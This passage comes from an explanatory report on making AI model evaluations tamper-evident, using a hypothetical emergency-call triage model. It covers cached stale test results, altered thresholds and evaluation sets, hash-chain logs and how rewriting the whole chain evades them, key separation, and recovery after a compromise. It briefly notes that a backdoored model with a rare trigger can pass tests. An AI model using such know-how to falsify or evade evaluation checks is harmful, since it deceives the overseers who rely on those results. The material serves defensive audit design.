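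The version that trusted the pipeline released a model whose compulsory explainability test had never run, because the pipeline determined which tests were required. The other two versions took the list of compulsory tests from a separate policy and detected that the test was missing. The emergency-call provider should likewise keep its list of five gates where the pipeline can't edit it.

**The gate tested a different model.** A signature alone doesn't rule this out, because last month's report has a genuine signature too. It also happens without an attacker, because many pipelines save time by reusing an old result if none of the files listed as its inputs has changed, and the list is often incomplete. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed 38,083 commits from 714 public machine learning pipelines. In 3.3% of commits, the pipeline would have reused a result even though code or settings behind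 it had changed, and 31% of pipelines had the problem at least once. Evaluation steps were the most prone to this. In 14 of the 40 cases the researchers examined by hand, the change would plausibly have altered the result.

One of the pipelines values homes for property tax in Cook County, Illinois. In January 2024 its developers corrected a line in the script that measures how evenly the model treats different properties. The pipeline's list of inputs didn't include the script, so the standard command would have kept the old measurements. The replay found outdated results in 83 of 264 commits. After the developers added the scripts to the list in August 2024, the replay found none in the next 141 commits.

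An incomplete list of inputs was also the only problem that the full version of the final gate failed to catch. Software can fill in most of the list by tracing which code each step imports. In the replay, this cut the share of affected commits from 3.3% to 0.4%, while the share of steps that had to run rose only slightly, from 16.6% to 18.4%.

**Someone changed the threshold or the evaluation set.** An attacker could raise the limit from 10 missed calls to 50 for one afternoon, or remove the 30 hardest calls from the evaluation set. The report would then accurately record the result of an altered test. If the report contains the digest of the gate's definition, the inspector can compare it with that of the version the safety lead approved. This check fails if the attacker can also approve definitions, and Mukhopadhyay and Nalla assume that the active policy is protected.

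### A three-entry hash chain

A hash chain exposes later edits by including each entry's digest in the calculation of the next one. Real systems use SHA-256, but a toy formula is enough to show how this works:

digest = the last three digits of (31 × previous digest + 17 × missed calls)

The first entry uses 0 as the previous digest. Suppose the model missed 8 calls in August, 14 in September and 7 in October. The September model failed the gate, but someone released it anyway and now wants to change the 14 to a 9.

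| Entry | Original calculation | Original digest | Digest after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| August: 8 missed | 31 × 0 + 17 × 8 = 136 | 136 | 136 |
| September: 14 missed, edited to 9 | 31 × 136 + 17 × 14 = 4,454 | 454 | 369 |
| October: 7 missed | 31 × 454 + 17 × 7 = 14,193 | 193 | 558 |

If the editor changes only the 14, the stored digest 454 no longer matches the September entry. Replacing 454 with 369 fixes that mismatch but creates one in October. The editor can then replace 193 with 558 to make the whole chain consistent again, and only someone who had kept a copy of the original 193 would notice.

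*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) reports 2,000 trials in which a program edited, reordered, deleted or inserted an entry in a chain, and verification detected every change. The trials didn't include an attacker who also recalculated the rest of the chain. Nakrani acknowledges that this attack would succeed unless an outside party held the latest digest. Recording time is no obstacle, since each entry took about 22 microseconds.

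Someone can also cut entries off the end of the log, which leaves a shorter but valid chain. The memory software in *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) guards against this by saving the chain's length and latest digest in a separate file. Because that file is on the same machine, an intruder there could change both the file and the chain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) argues more generally that a log the operator runs still requires trust in the operator, and proposes recording digests on a blockchain.

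A simpler option is for the emergency-call provider to send the latest digest to all 30 control rooms with every release. Anyone changing the entries it covers would then have to change 30 copies of the digest held by other organisations. The provider can still rewrite the newest entries until the digest goes out, so it should send the digest as soon as testing ends.

Checking the chain can't reveal an entry that was false from the start. If an intruder on the test machine records 8 missed calls in August when the model missed 40, the first digest is still 136 and every later check succeeds. The provider can detect the false entry only by repeating the test elsewhere. If a clean machine repeats one randomly chosen gate out of five each month, an intruder who falsifies one gate every month has a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of going undetected for six months. Repeating all five would normally expose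 the intruder in the first month.

A chain also can't restore a deleted report. Standard Intelligence recommends write-once storage, in which even the owner of the cloud account can't delete a file before a set date. If LiteLLM had stored its run logs this way, it would have kept the records its attacker deleted.

### Who should hold the keys and the logs

The people who build the model shouldn't be able to sign its test results. In one of Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's scenarios, the model team signed the result of its own robustness test. The pipeline version that checked only for a valid signature accepted the result because the team's key was genuine. The test machine should have its own key, and the final gate should accept only results signed with that key.

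The log needs different administrators from the pipeline. If one engineer's account can both release a model and delete the log, anyone who steals that account can do the same. A provider could put the log in a separate cloud account run by its quality manager and allow the pipeline to add entries but not change them.

### What an assessor can check

According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), if an AI system scored grant applications inside trusted hardware, an outsider could confirm that the hardware's signature is genuine, that the approved model and instructions were loaded, that the system scored the file the applicant submitted, that nobody changed the output, and when the scoring took place. These checks would show that the agreed procedure ran on the agreed file, but not that the score was fair.

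An assessor of the emergency-call tool could check a year's records in a few days. Software can confirm that each of the 12 releases has five results for the right digest and that the chain ends in the digest the control rooms hold. The assessor would learn more by testing a control room's copy of the image on 500 new life-threatening calls. If the model misses 4% of these calls instead of the claimed 1%, the assessor should find about 20 missed calls rather than five.

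Repeating the provider's own steps could be much harder. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tried to rerun 40 of the steps they had flagged, but only three produced a usable comparison, because files or packages were missing or the code failed. The assessor also can't establish whether the test machine was clean a year ago, or whether experienced dispatchers labelled the evaluation calls honestly.

The provider may assess itself before selling the tool, so no outsider has to do any of this. Standard Intelligence argues that self-assessment is not a lighter obligation than third-party assessment. The requirements are the same, but a provider assessing its own model has an incentive to pass it because it earns money from sales. At a minimum, the assessor should be able to run a test without the engineering team's help.

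Hiring an outside firm doesn't guarantee independence either. In March 2026 an anonymous former client of Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, alleged that the company produced fake evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions for them (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). Delve's founders deny this and call it a smear campaign built on fabricated claims and selected screenshots, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). The allegations are unproven, but a customer who could inspect the underlying test records and repeat a few of the tests could have found out whether they were true, which would have been hard to do from a finished report alone.

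### Which evidence survives a compromise

After an attack, the provider has to decide which past releases and test results it can still rely on. The AI Act requires the provider to correct or withdraw a system that doesn't comply, but doesn't explain how to make that decision.

The provider must first work out the earliest date the intruder could have got in, which may be long before the first sign of damage. Suppose the attack followed LiteLLM's dates, with a key exposed on 27 May, the first known intrusion on 10 October and a malicious release on 21 October. If the provider releases a model on the first of each month, the five regular releases from June to October are suspect when counting from 27 May, but none are when counting from 10 October. The provider should count from May unless logs that the intruder couldn't alter show that nobody used the key before October.

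Mukhopadhyay and Nalla specify when an old test result still counts. It must be an unexpired pass, signed by an authorised signer under the current rules for that test, for the same intended use and input files. They also assume that nobody has stolen the signing keys and that the test machine reports what it measured. If an attacker takes over the test machine, both assumptions fail, so a worthless result can still meet every formal condition.

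| Evidence | Does it still stand? | What the provider should do |
|---|---|---|
| Test reports from before 27 May | yes, if the chain matches a digest that customers received before then | keep them |
| Reports the test machine has signed since 27 May | no, even with a valid signature | repeat the tests |
| Results from a second pipeline with its own accounts and keys | yes, if investigators find no intrusion there | compare them with the suspect reports |
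| The evaluation set and gate definitions | yes, if their digests match copies from before 27 May | restore any that differ |
| Weights trained since 27 May | no, even if they pass new tests | train them again from verified data |
| The control rooms' own dispatch records | yes | search them for emergencies the tool ranked too low |

The dates inside the reports don't prove when the reports were written, because an intruder with the signing key can write a report today and date it April. The digests that the control rooms received in April and May show which reports existed then.

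The provider has to repeat the tests on a newly installed machine with new keys, the restored evaluation set and a reviewed copy of the test script, because the old machine could produce the same false results again. It should take the images from the control rooms' servers, since the registry may no longer hold what customers installed.

The provider also needs to retrain the model, because a model with a backdoor could still pass testing if the trigger is rare. If each month's training starts from the previous month's weights, tampering in June could carry through to October, so the provider has to go back to the May model. Until the new model is ready, the control rooms could run the May version or answer calls in the order they arrive.
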